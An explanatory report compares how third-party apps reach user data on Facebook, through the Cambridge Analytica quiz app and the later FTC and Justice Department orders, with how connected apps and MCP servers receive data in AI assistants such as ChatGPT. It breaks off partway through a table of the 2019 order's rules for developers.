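# Third-party app access to user data: the Cambridge Analytica case and the governance of AI assistant plugins and app stores

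## How apps obtain user data on a social network and in an AI assistant

Third-party app access means that a service holding people's data lets outside developers' software read part of it, usually after a user agrees. In the best-known example, outside apps on Facebook could collect data between 2010 and 2015 about the people who installed them and about those people's friends. One quiz app passed such data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later restricted what apps could reach, and regulators and courts took up the matter. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT now have outside apps too, and the assistants also read their users' mail, messages and bank records. To judge whether Facebook's failure and repair show how to control the apps that people attach to AI assistants, we first have to trace how data reaches apps in each system.

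### A request on a social network

A platform is a service that holds user data and lets outside developers build on it. Developers access that data through an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests that one program can make to another for data or actions, rather than directly from the platform's database. An app can request a user's birthday, for example, only if the API includes that request. Facebook opened its interface for developers, the Graph API, in April 2010.

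A permission is a named category of data or action that a user grants to an app, such as "read my photos". Technical documents often call a permission a "scope".

For permissions of this kind to work, the platform has to recognise an app and record what its user agreed to. The crude way is for the user to give the app their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a widely used internet standard for app access, lists several problems with this. The app has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs, with no time limit. The user can't cut off one app without changing the password, which cuts off all of them. A break-in at any one app exposes everything the password protects.

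An access token lets an app reach a user's data without the user's password. The token is a string of characters that the platform issues to one app, giving it particular permissions for a particular period. Hardt's example is a printing service that needs someone's private photos from a photo-sharing site. The site gives the service a token, so the service never receives the person's username or password.

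Now take an invented user, Ana, who wants reminders of her friends' birthdays and installs a reminder app on a social network. Under the standard, a request runs roughly like this:

1. The app sends Ana to a screen that the platform controls. She signs in there, sees which permissions the app wants, and approves them.
2. The platform gives the app proof of her approval. The app exchanges the proof for an access token.
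3. The app sends a request through the API, with the token attached, asking for the birthdays of Ana's friends.
4. The platform checks that the token is valid and covers the request, then returns the data.
5. The app saves a copy on its developer's own servers.

The token does not control the fifth step. If Ana withdraws her approval, the platform can refuse the app's next request, but the birthdays are already on someone else's machine. The app's access can also continue after she closes it. The standard allows for a second credential, the refresh token, which an app can use to get new access tokens after the old ones expire.

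Ana is the installer, the person who installs or connects an app and grants its permissions. Her friend Ben has never heard of the reminder app, but its records now include his birthday. He is a bystander, a person whose data an app accesses through someone else's permission.

When someone installed a Facebook app, the app could also collect data about that person's friends. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), filed against Facebook over its privacy practices, calls the installers "App Users" and their friends "Affected Friends". According to the complaint, the first version of the Graph API showed the installer a permission screen but did not require developers to ask the friends anything. Once the installer approved, Facebook automatically sent the friends' data, unless a friend had found and switched off a setting on a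 separate page. The complaint lists thirty kinds of data that a developer could collect about each friend, including birthday, hometown, check-ins, photos, relationship details, work history, and religious and political views.

### A request in an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a product that people talk to in ordinary language. It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model can't look up a flight or open a calendar by itself, so the assistant's makers give it tools, which are functions that other software carries out.

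A tool call is a request that the model writes and sends to such software, containing whatever data the model puts in it. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives a simple example. A developer tells the model that a weather tool exists and needs a location. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model first writes a short structured request that names the tool and gives "Paris" as the location. The surrounding software runs the request, gets back a temperature of 25 degrees, and sends the model the original question, the tool call and the result. The model then writes a sentence for the user. By default the model determines whether to use a tool and how many times, though a developer can force a particular choice or narrow the options.

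A connected app is an outside service that a user links to an assistant in this way. (OpenAI has at different times used the words plugin, Action, connector and app.) The sequence is the same as for the weather tool, but the model now has much more to draw on when it fills in the request:

1. The model reads its working text, which developers call the context. This holds the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools, and it may hold facts that the assistant has remembered from earlier conversations.
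2. It chooses a tool, going by the descriptions.
3. It writes the tool call, which means deciding what to put in each field.
4. The assistant sends the call to the connected app, sometimes after asking the user to approve it.
5. The app does its work on its own servers and replies. The reply goes into the working text, where the model can use it for the rest of the conversation.

In the third step, the model writes a new request each time, drawing on everything in its context. The reminder app has no equivalent step, because a programmer wrote its request in advance and it asks for the same fields every time. OpenAI's help page *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who asks the design service Canva, through ChatGPT, to design a flyer "for my business". Canva may receive the fact that the business is dog-walking, which the user did not mention in the request but ChatGPT had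 saved in memory earlier.

*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2024) traces the life cycle of a request to a plugin in the first generation of ChatGPT plugins, in 2023. Each plugin's developer wrote one description for humans and a separate one for the model, which used it to choose a plugin. The model then worked out from the plugin's specification what data to send. It could add details that were not in the user's message, such as the user's country and state. Users and plugins had no direct contact except at a few moments, such as logging in.

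OpenAI's descriptions of how much an app can see differ slightly. The help page says apps access and use "relevant context" from conversations and memories, which sounds as if they can search through both. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), written for business customers, says an app has no standing access to a user's memories and receives only what the particular outgoing request contains. The two descriptions are consistent if the assistant selects what to send. The model can search Ana's past conversations and may copy part of them into its request to Canva, which can't search them itself.

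An app also receives some information that the model does not select. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, this can include an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), device type, language settings and approximate location. For instance, the property site Zillow can show homes near a user who has not typed a town.

Tokens work in the assistant much as they did in the reminder app. When a connected app needs access to an account, the user signs in with the outside service and approves the permissions there. ChatGPT receives a token instead of the password. OpenAI keeps credentials, including the token, out of the text that the model reads, partly to guard against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides text in a document or message so that the model treats it as an instruction. Such an attack is unlikely to extract a token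 that the model has never read. However, the data that the token unlocks still passes through the model's working text.

In ChatGPT, "permissions" can mean either the access that an outside service grants or the settings called "app permissions", which range from always asking the user to allowing all actions for certain apps. OpenAI states that these settings give an app no new access. They only determine when ChatGPT asks the user before using the access it already has. To remove access, a user has to disconnect the app.

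OpenAI warns users that disconnecting an app does not automatically delete existing chats, saved files or memories. Ana would have to go through those herself. Copies of her data can therefore remain with the app's developer and in the assistant.

### The Model Context Protocol

ChatGPT's apps run on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026), and in December 2025 it passed to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. A service that wants to offer tools runs an MCP server, a program that publishes a list of the tools with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The assistant fetches this list and combines it with those from all other connected servers, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture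 overview*. The model picks a tool from the combined list, and the assistant sends the server a call with the tool's name and inputs. Under the protocol's design principles, the full conversation history stays with the assistant, and a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The standard does not cover what the assistant does with that history. By July 2026 developers were downloading the main MCP software kits almost half a billion times a month, by the project's own count, but that figure includes automated downloads and does not measure how many people use the apps.

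### Two directions of flow

Every tool call sends something out and nearly every reply brings something back, so it is more useful to classify transfers by where the user's data started. The data can start in the assistant and go to an outside app, or start in a mail, message or bank service and go to the assistant. The company that runs the assistant has a different role in each case.

| | App on Facebook, 2010–2015 | Assistant sends data out | Assistant draws data in |
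|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data starts | Facebook | The assistant's conversations and memories | A mail, message or bank service |
| Who receives it | The app's developer | The connected app's developer | The company behind the assistant |
| What the user approves | Permissions on Facebook's screen | The connection and, on some settings, each call | Permissions on the outside service's screen |
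| What picks out the data | The app's requests, within its permissions | Mainly the model, when it writes the tool call | The model's searches, within the permissions |

In the Canva flyer example, user data leaves the platform. ChatGPT, the platform, holds the conversation, and Canva, the third-party app, receives part of it. A malicious or careless app can misuse the data it receives, and the user depends on OpenAI to check the app and on the model to send no more than the task needs.

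The roles reverse when the assistant brings in data from another service. If Ana connects her Gmail account so that ChatGPT can search her mail, Google is the platform. Google shows her the permission screen and issues the token, and OpenAI can access her mail only within the limits of her Google account permissions and any workspace settings. OpenAI is now in the position of the birthday app's developer, as the outside party that asks for access, receives the data and may keep some of it.

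The permissions in this direction can be broad. OpenAI's guide to its older built-in connectors, which let developers link a model to common services, lists the scope each tool requires. The Microsoft Outlook tools that list, search and fetch messages require "Mail.Read". The corresponding Gmail tools also only search and read messages, but they require "gmail.modify", which covers changing messages as well. In Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service, the model can search chats and channel messages and list the members of a chat. In each case, the token limits what the model can read, and the searches the model writes determine which messages it does read.

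An assistant can also read user data without the user first asking a question. According to OpenAI, eligible ChatGPT users can set up tasks that start when a new message arrives in Gmail or a Slack channel, and these tasks work within the permissions the user has already given. The sender of the message then triggers the task, and may not know that an assistant is reading the mailbox.

That sender is also a bystander. Ana is again the installer. If Ben has written to her about a holiday they are planning, her permission for the mailbox covers his message, but nobody has asked him. Ben can also be a bystander when no mailbox is involved, because Ana may have told the assistant about him in conversation.

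Both flows can occur in a single exchange. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to find the dates in Ben's last message and then use a travel app to look for a hotel room for the two of them. The assistant retrieves Ben's message from Gmail. The model reads it and writes a tool call to the travel app with the dates, the town and perhaps Ben's name. Google's permission screen covered access to the message, and whatever Ana agreed to when she connected the travel app covered the tool call, but the model selects which details from the message go into that call.

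## The Facebook quiz app that collected friends' profiles

The quiz app in the Cambridge Analytica case collected friends' data in much the same way as Ana's birthday app. The fullest official account comes from the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC issued its *Complaint* against Cambridge Analytica in July 2019. It adopted the complaint's facts in the *Opinion of the Commission* by Commissioner Noah Phillips, which it signed that November and announced in December. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint. The FTC's rules let it treat unanswered allegations as fact, so nobody tested these allegations at a hearing.

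The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), the UK's data protection regulator, provides a second official account. It reviewed seized computers, internal emails and interviews with former staff, and reported to Parliament by letter. The two agencies cooperated, so their accounts are not fully independent, but they agree on most of what follows.

### A contract to score voters

Cambridge Analytica was an American company, formed in December 2013, that offered voter profiling and marketing to political campaigns. The British firm SCL Elections owned part of it. Alexander Nix ran both companies, which shared staff, and SCL signed the contract for the Facebook work on Cambridge Analytica's behalf.

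Around the start of 2014 the two firms learned of research at the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre. The researchers had built an algorithm that predicted Facebook users' personalities from the public pages they had "liked", such as those of films, bands and politicians. It scored people on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (OCEAN for short). For example, liking pages about George W. Bush, hip-hop and the film *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* could point to a conservative and conventional personality. The researchers argued that the algorithm might predict someone's personality better than their colleagues, friends or even spouse could, and that its predictions were more accurate the more pages the person had liked.

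SCL's representatives approached academics at the centre and also Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the same university who had earlier analysed aggregated data with Facebook. Two of the academics, Stillwell and Kosinski, already had a working model. Kogan told the UK Parliament in *Written evidence* that the two wanted $500,000 to work on the project and that SCL thought this unreasonable for models with no commercial record. Kogan ended up doing both the data collection and the modelling.

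Kogan also had an app, the CPW Lab app, named after his research group. He had registered it before April 2014, when Facebook announced version 2 of the Graph API, which would stop apps from collecting data about an installer's friends. The restriction applied to new apps immediately, but existing apps had a one-year grace period. Kogan's app therefore kept its version 1 access, which in the FTC's view made him an appealing partner. In May 2014 he applied to keep wider access after the grace period. According to the ICO, Facebook refused but let the app keep running until the period ended.

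On 29 May 2014 Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), and on 4 June GSR signed a contract with SCL. SCL would supply voter records, and GSR would collect Facebook data on people in eleven U.S. states, score their personalities, match the scores to the voter records and send the results to SCL. GSR kept the original data and licensed SCL to use it. Kogan then converted the CPW Lab app into the quiz app, which the FTC calls the GSRApp and the public came to know as "thisisyourdigitallife".

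The FTC alleged that SCL and Cambridge Analytica rewrote the app's terms of use, added survey questions (some on national security, for a client interested in the subject) and paid all the costs, which came to more than $500,000. When Kogan testified in London, he put the payment at $800,000 and said that most of it went to the people who took the survey, according to Verdict's *What we learnt from Aleksandr Kogan's testimony today*.

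### A false assurance

The partners first ran a small trial to see whether they could match Facebook profiles with voter records, because the scores would have had little value to SCL otherwise. After the trial succeeded, the survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans in four waves in the summer of 2014, drawing on panels of people paid to answer surveys. Participants received a few dollars for finishing the survey and letting the app collect their Facebook data.

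At first, about half of them refused the second part. In response, the partners added an assurance where the app asked for permission: "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". They said they were interested in people's demographics and likes.

This was false, because the app collected each installer's Facebook User ID, a permanent identifier that leads to that person's profile. Phillips inferred from the timing that the partners added the sentence to get people to agree, and that it probably changed a substantial number of people's decisions. This inference seems fair, but he gives no refusal rate from after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

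These are the fields that the app collected, according to the FTC:

| Field | From installers | From their friends |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook User ID | Yes | Yes |
| Name | Not listed | Yes |
| Gender | Yes | Yes |
| Birthdate | Yes | Yes |
| Current city | Yes | Yes |
| Likes of public pages | Yes | Yes |
| Friends list | Yes | No |

The list is short compared with the thirty kinds of friend data that version 1 made available. Oddly, "name" appears on the friends' list but not on the installers' list. Only the installers had been given a promise about their names.

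The FTC's case over the app rested on the promise made to the people who installed it. The agency charged Cambridge Analytica only with deception, and the app had deceived only the installers, since nobody had told their friends anything. An honest permission request would have removed the basis for the charge. Fewer people would probably have agreed to it, but the app could still have collected the same data about the friends of everyone who did.

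### How many people the app reached

The FTC counted 250,000 to 270,000 installers in the United States and 50 to 65 million friends. That is about 185 to 260 friends for each installer, so fewer than one in 180 people in the data had installed the app. If Kogan's figure of $800,000 is right, the data cost between one and two cents per friend.

Facebook gave a larger number in April 2018, when its chief technology officer wrote in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018) that Cambridge Analytica may have improperly received the information of up to 87 million people. Mark Zuckerberg explained the figure to reporters the same day, in a call published in Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018). Facebook had no logs of when Kogan's app had asked for each installer's friends, so its staff worked out the longest friends list each installer could have had during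 the period and assumed that the app had made its request at that moment. Zuckerberg was confident that the true number was no higher and said that it "very well could be less".

So 87 million is an upper limit. It is a worldwide figure and includes the people who installed the app, who numbered about 300,000 across all countries according to the ICO. TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook* puts about 70.5 million of the 87 million in the United States, still somewhat above the FTC's range. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *87m Facebook users may have actually had their data exposed* (2018) reported that Cambridge Analytica disputed the 87 million figure.

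The ICO found that Kogan's company gave SCL data, or scores derived from it, on about 30 million registered American voters. The SEC's *Complaint* (2019), in which the U.S. financial markets regulator accused Facebook of misleading its investors, also puts the transfer at about 30 million users. This figure is lower than 87 million partly because it covers only Americans whose profiles matched a voter record. The missing logs also contribute to the gap, because without them Facebook could only estimate how much data it had handed over.

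The imbalance between installers and friends could be even greater outside the United States. Facebook told the ICO that 1,040 people in the UK had used the app (it also gave the figure as 1,765) and estimated that the app had collected data on at least a million people there. Many of them were presumably friends of installers in other countries.

### Scoring people who had answered nothing

The friends had taken no survey, yet SCL wanted personality scores for them. Kogan produced these with a predictive model, a program that learns a pattern from examples and applies it to new cases. The installers supplied the examples, because for them he had both survey answers and likes:

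1. An installer answered the survey, which gave a score for, say, extraversion.
2. The app collected the pages that the installer had liked.
3. Kogan trained an algorithm on the installers' scores and likes together, until it could estimate the scores from the likes alone.
4. He ran the trained algorithm on each friend's likes.
5. He attached a confidence level to every score. In general he required at least ten likes before he trusted one.

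The simplest model of this kind gives each page a weight and adds up the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average installer scores 50 for extraversion, fans of a nightclub's page tend to score 6 points above average, and fans of a chess page tend to score 4 below. If Ben has liked both pages, the model gives him 50 + 6 − 4 = 52. Ben has never seen the survey, but the model can estimate his score from only his likes, which the app got through Ana, and the answers of strangers with similar tastes.

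Each of the four waves asked different questions, so as well as personality, Kogan could estimate how interested people were in politics, which side they leaned toward, how often they voted, how consistently they backed one party, and what they thought about particular controversial issues.

A campaign that worked from lists of voters could not use a score attached only to a Facebook profile. GSR and SCL therefore matched profiles to voters by name, date of birth and location, three of the six fields the app took from friends. The ICO found that GSR had selected its data points specifically to make this match possible. SCL already held a large database of voter files and commercial consumer data, and the match added information to the records of people in it. The resulting record could include a person's voter ID, name, address, age, predicted personality, voting frequency and likely party.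 The purpose of the contract was to identify people, so the assurance that the app would take no identifiable information was false about the whole project as well as about one field.

SCL then used its own algorithms to make more predictions about everyone in the database, including their partisanship. Some of this work drew on likes for pages such as "the Bible", "gay rights" and "National Rifle Association". SCL wanted to find clusters of similar people whom campaigns could target with advertising.

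The early deliveries, in the autumn of 2014, covered about 2.1 million voters. A second agreement in January 2015 extended the work to the other 39 states, with a more limited set of personality scores, and Kogan testified that SCL paid £230,000 for it. Under an addendum in April 2015, GSR gave SCL the Facebook data that Kogan had used to train the algorithm and told it which people had liked any of about 500 pages that SCL had chosen. This gave SCL, which had mainly bought scores until then, material to build its own models. The ICO found that SCL staff were discussing into 2015 how to repeat the survey work without Kogan. The partners failed to agree on another project and stopped working together after the last transfer, in May 2015.

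### The deletion that failed

By then GSR had passed subsets of the data, or at least scores modelled from it, to SCL and Cambridge Analytica, to the universities of Cambridge and Toronto, and to Eunoia Technologies, the company of former SCL employee Christopher Wylie. Facebook (2018) conceded that Kogan had obtained the data through its normal channels, but said he had broken its rules by passing it on.

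In December 2015 the *Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica was drawing on research covering tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had not given permission. According to The Intercept, Kogan disputed this at the time, telling the *Guardian* that his surveys on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had collected no more than a couple of thousand responses for any one client. After the report, Facebook removed the app and demanded that everyone who held the data destroy it. Kogan, Wylie and Cambridge Analytica all certified that they had done so.

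The ICO later found that in early 2016 the company's staff ran keyword searches on its servers to find and delete what GSR had sent. Around 3 April 2017, Nix signed a certificate for Facebook stating that SCL had accounted for all the data and permanently destroyed it, in backups as well as live systems. At about the same time, employees were running scripts to delete more of it from linked databases and backup files, including a database called "kogan_import", so the first search had missed a good deal. In internal emails, staff tried to establish whether they had deleted the data, and the ICO found confusion among them about how well the process had worked.

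In March 2018 Facebook announced that it had received reports that some of the data had not been deleted. The FTC alleged in 2019 that individuals or other entities still had the data, or models based on it. During its investigation, the ICO found data stored in personal Gmail accounts and on servers with little thought for security, and could not always establish whether it came from Kogan's app. The ICO required the people it contacted to certify that they had deleted the data, as Facebook had done earlier.

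Certificates were a weak control because the people who signed them had a reason to keep the data, and Facebook accepted their word. Even an honest signatory would have struggled to ensure that all the data was gone, given backups, linked databases and staff who each used several email accounts. Derived work made this harder still, because someone could delete every like in a database, keep the weights that Kogan's algorithm learned from them, and use those weights to score anyone whose likes became available later. The passage that the ICO quotes from Nix's certificate mentions user data and friend data but not scores or models.

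### The orders to delete the data and the models

The FTC's orders formally closed that gap. Kogan and Nix both settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order as to Respondent Aleksandr Kogan*, which became final in December 2019, gave him ten days to delete everything collected through the app and any work product that originated from it, "including any algorithms or equations". He also had ten days to give the FTC the name, address and phone number of everyone with whom he had shared any of it. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order as to Respondent Alexander Nix* has the same deletion terms, and both orders last twenty years.

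Cambridge Analytica never settled, so the Federal Trade Commission imposed terms on it. Its *Final Order* repeats the requirement to delete data and algorithms, and permanently bars the company and its successors from using, selling or benefiting from either.

None of the three orders included a fine, but they improved on Facebook's certificates. Each man had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury, while a false certificate to Facebook had carried no comparable risk. The FTC could also demand further reports and records from both men. But it still depended on the holders of the data to list everyone who had received it, and the orders came more than four years after the last transfer. The orders also allowed for delay where a regulator held the material. The ICO still had much of what it had seized from SCL, and it did not report until October 2020 that it was returning items to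 the firm's administrators and making sure that data, models and derivatives were safely destroyed.

In Britain, SCL Elections was fined £18,000 after the ICO prosecuted it for ignoring an enforcement notice, and Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty. After the ICO made a referral to the UK's Insolvency Service, Nix was banned from acting as a company director for seven years.

### What is known about political use

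The ICO concluded that the data was probably meant for targeted political advertising. It suspected that campaigns had used some of the data, or scores modelled from it, including in the 2016 U.S. presidential election, but it could not determine from the digital evidence whether any specific campaign had used any specific part. The ICO was more certain that campaigns could not have used the data in the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, because Kogan had given SCL data on American voters. Cambridge Analytica appears to have done limited work for the campaign group Leave.EU, but with membership data from the political party UKIP.

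There are also reasons to doubt how well the scores worked. SCL mostly used standard methods from free software libraries. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO thought they were likely much less accurate for anyone else. Nearly everyone Kogan scored was in this second group, because he had no survey answers from the friends to train on. Some SCL employees were sceptical too, and worried about the gap between the company's public statements and its work. SCL claimed in its marketing material to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration.

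Kogan testified that his findings were unlikely to have swayed the 2016 election and that his predictions were of no use for finely targeted advertisements. He had an interest in minimizing the harm. Nix and his colleagues, who told Kogan that their clients' feedback was very positive, had an interest in overstating the product's value. The ICO's more measured view deserves more weight, but its evidence was incomplete because some of the devices it seized were encrypted or damaged and several senior figures refused interviews. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020), a former member of the parliamentary sub-committee that had pressed for the findings objected that the ICO had sent a letter of limited scope instead of the full report it had promised. The former member also objected that the ICO had left out newer evidence, such as a Channel 4 News investigation into the Trump campaign's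 efforts to deter African Americans from voting.

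## Facebook's rules for developers and the US orders of 2012 and 2019

Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing his data to SCL. He had accepted those rules when he registered his app, and Facebook already had several controls on apps by then. It tightened them in 2014, and U.S. authorities imposed their own in 2012 and 2019. Most of the evidence on how well these controls worked comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's July 2019 complaint. Facebook had already agreed to settle without admitting or denying the allegations, so they were never tested at trial. The complaint's quotations from Facebook's internal documents are harder to dispute than its account of the company's motives.

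### An opt-out on a separate page

Ben, whose birthday went to Ana's reminder app, could have set Facebook to show his birthday only to friends. That would not have stopped the developers of his friends' apps from getting it. To keep his data from them, he needed to use a separate setting called "Apps others use".

Ben was unlikely to find this setting. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he first had to realise that his friends' apps could collect his data. He then had to click a tab marked "Apps", which did not indicate that it covered apps he had never installed, and scroll past the settings for his own apps to the bottom of the page. There, Facebook explained that people who could see his information "can bring it with them when they use apps". Facebook did not tell users about this sharing anywhere else on the settings pages. Unless Ben changed the settings, Facebook shared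 every category except his religious and political views and whether he was interested in men or women.

A second switch, called "Platform", stopped the sharing completely, but Ben could no longer use any Facebook apps if he used it. The warning beside it described what he would lose but didn't mention that his friends' apps were collecting his data until he used the switch.

Very few people changed either setting, though the complaint gives no percentage. Those who left the settings alone were not necessarily content. A person who used no apps had no reason to open a page about apps, and a 2013 survey by Facebook found that users worried about sharing data with apps and thought apps asked for more than they needed.

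Around the time of its 2012 settlement with the FTC, Facebook added a line to its main privacy page reminding users that the people they shared with could pass information on to apps. It removed the line from the desktop site about four months after the settlement took effect. In about March 2013 it removed the line from the mobile version too, along with a link to the apps page. Privacy Checkup, a tool Facebook launched in September 2014 to help people review their settings, listed the apps a user had installed but not the apps that could get the user's information through friends.

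### Promises from developers

By 2012 the platform had more than 36 million outside apps. To register one, a developer ticked a box agreeing to Facebook's policies, which were strict on paper. An app could request only the data it needed to run or to improve the user's experience. Developers could not pass data to an advertising network or data broker, directly or indirectly, even in aggregated, anonymous or derived form. Kogan's personality scores closely resembled the derived data covered by this ban.

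The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Facebook generally did not check whether developers could or would keep these promises before giving them access. Facebook routinely granted broad permissions without asking whether an app needed the data. An automated tool tested whether each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but nobody then read the policy to see whether it met Facebook's rules. SCL and Cambridge Analytica helped rewrite the quiz app's terms of use, and the tool could not have detected a problem in the wording.

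Facebook relied instead on punishing violations that came to its attention. By then the developer already had the data, and Facebook had little view of what happened on other companies' servers. Facebook removed Kogan's app only in response to a newspaper report, about seven months after his last transfer to SCL. The government also alleged that the punishment and its speed depended partly on how much money the developer brought Facebook.

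### The 2012 order and its assessor

The FTC had objected to the sharing of friends' data well before Kogan's project. Its first complaint accused Facebook of deceiving people who had limited their information to friends, because the developers of apps their friends used could still get it. Facebook settled without admitting a violation, and the resulting order became final in August 2012 and was to last at least twenty years.

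The 2012 order did not ban Facebook from letting apps collect data about people who did not use them. Part I prohibited Facebook from misleading users about how much they could control their information and who could access it. Part II required express consent for some sharing that went beyond a user's privacy settings. Part IV required Facebook to run a privacy programme that identified foreseeable risks, including unauthorised collection, and to test its safeguards against them. An app collecting non-users' data was a foreseeable risk, but the order left the choice of safeguards to Facebook.

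An outside assessor was supposed to check Facebook's privacy controls. Facebook chose the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and obtained a report on the first 180 days and then one every two years. The assessor had to describe the controls, explain why they suited a company of Facebook's size, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protection. Only the first report went to the FTC automatically. Facebook kept the later ones and had to supply them within ten days if the FTC asked.

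In these reports Facebook claimed to have controls that would detect serious misuse by developers. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Facebook never told the assessor that it treated profitable developers more leniently, and the practice appeared in none of the reports. An assessor who examined the written policies would have found sensible penalties and no sign that Facebook applied them unevenly. The order was in force the whole time the quiz app operated and did not stop it.

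### What Facebook's own records showed

By August 2013 Facebook had decided to stop apps from collecting friends' data. It explained in an internal document that users "should not be able to act as a proxy" to obtain information about friends who had shown no interest in an app. Critics made almost exactly the same objection five years later. Facebook did not close the access for ordinary developers until the end of April 2015, and Kogan's survey ran in the summer of 2014.

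In September 2013 Facebook audited a set of apps to decide whether to withdraw their permissions. Over 30 days the apps had made hundreds of millions of requests for data, including friends' photos, work histories, relationships and locations. One app had made more than 450 million requests, or about 33 per monthly user, which implies nearly 14 million monthly users and roughly one request per user per day.

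The ratio is weaker evidence than it first appears, because an app that people open daily might have a good reason to make a request each time. The reactions of Facebook's staff are stronger evidence. One employee was surprised to learn that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". A month later, senior managers noted that developers were making more than 800 billion requests a month across the platform and were widely misusing the permissions for friends' data. Reports that managers considered in 2014 showed that more than 13,000 apps were requesting friends' data every day.

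Facebook therefore knew a good deal about the risk, but in 2013 it considered basing apps' access to data on their mobile advertising spending, according to internal documents described in the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint. Facebook would ask developers that spent more than $250,000 to confirm that they needed the data, and would end access for those that spent less. The complaint doesn't establish how many apps Facebook treated this way. The threshold had nothing to do with privacy, since a large advertiser can misuse user data as easily as a small one.

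### Version 2 and the developers who kept access

Facebook announced version 2 of the Graph API on 30 April 2014, at its annual developer conference. An app could no longer collect data about a user's friends unless those friends had also joined the app. Facebook also introduced app review, in which its staff checked an app before it could request the more sensitive permissions. As Mark Zuckerberg later told the U.S. Congress, developers now needed approval to request anything beyond a user's public profile, friend list and email address.

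The first of these changes was the most effective control in this history. The interface had no request that would return Ben's birthday to an app he had never used, so the protection did not depend on Ben finding a setting or on a developer's honesty. Under version 2, the quiz app could have collected data only about the people who installed it.

Facebook was also right to refuse Kogan's request for wider permissions, but the refusal made no difference because existing apps had a one-year grace period. The public did not hear about this grace period. At the conference, Facebook said that "everyone has to choose to share their own data with an app themselves", as though the change had already happened. The U.S. Department of Justice charged this as a separate violation of the 2012 order.

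Facebook shut down version 1 for most developers on 30 April 2015 but privately let more than two dozen keep some or all of their access to friends' data. These developers, which the complaint does not name, included gaming, retail and technology companies, dating apps and other social media services. Some kept this access for a few months and others for years. A few had received it as part of a test, and Facebook left it active until June 2018, three months after the Cambridge Analytica story became a worldwide scandal.

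Users couldn't tell whether one of these companies could bypass their privacy settings, because the settings looked the same either way. Staff can also forget to end exceptions like these, as happened with the test access. That lapse suggests Facebook needed an expiry date on each exception as much as it needed a stricter policy.

### The objection from rivals and researchers

Closing an API also takes data away from honest developers. Some of them competed with Facebook, and critics argue that privacy gave the company a respectable reason to weaken them. The 2019 complaint partly supports this. While Facebook prepared the move to version 2, it looked at whether each affected app bought advertising, earned revenue for Facebook or offered its own users' data in return. Internal emails that a UK parliamentary committee published in December 2018 show an earlier example. In January 2013 Zuckerberg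 approved a proposal to cut off Vine, a video app Twitter had just launched, from the function that let its users find their Facebook friends.

Facebook replied that it stood by its decision to change the platform to stop people from sharing their friends' data with developers. It described the extra time that some companies received as short extensions, meant to keep features from breaking for their users. Zuckerberg wrote that staff had discussed many ideas for charging developers but that access stayed free. The reply is convincing about the change, because the old interface gave developers the data of people who had not agreed to share it, but much less so about the exceptions, because three years is not a short extension.

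No court has settled what Facebook's motive was. In an antitrust case that began in 2020, the FTC accused Facebook of giving developers access only if they did not compete with it. A federal judge removed those claims in January 2022, on the ground that Facebook had dropped the condition in 2018 and had last enforced it before then.

Many researchers had studied political communication and social networks through the same interfaces, and they lost more access when Facebook imposed further restrictions in April 2018. The media scholar Axel Bruns called the general loss of access an "APIcalypse" and argued that it protected platforms from critical study. Facebook responded by supporting an independent group of scholars, later called Social Science One, which would select research projects and arrange access to data under privacy safeguards. Keeping the old interface open only for academics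 would have been difficult, since Kogan was an academic.

Both objections apply more strongly to ending access for only some companies than to ending it altogether. If Facebook had ended access to friends' data for everyone on the same day, rivals would have had less reason to suspect favouritism, and friends would have had the protection that Facebook announced.

### The 2019 order

Facebook and the government settled the second federal case through the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019). Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. The judge approved the settlement in April 2020, and the FTC then replaced its 2012 order with the new terms, which were attached to the court's order.

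Part VII.E.1 contains the rules for developers. It applies when a developer gets user data from Facebook for an independent consumer app or website.

| Clause | What Facebook must do | Earlier practice |
|---|---|---|
| a | Make each developer certify every year that it follows the platform's terms, and state a permitted purpose for each type of data | One tick-box at registration |
| b | Cut off any type of data for which the developer certifies no purpose, and all data if it doesn't complete the certification within a grace period of at most 30 days | Permissions continued with no stated need |
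| c | Monitor developers through manual reviews and automated scans, with audits or other tests at least once a year | An automatic check for a working policy link |
| d | Penalise violations solely on their severity, nature and impact, the developer's malice or record, and the law | Lighter treatment for developers who brought in money |

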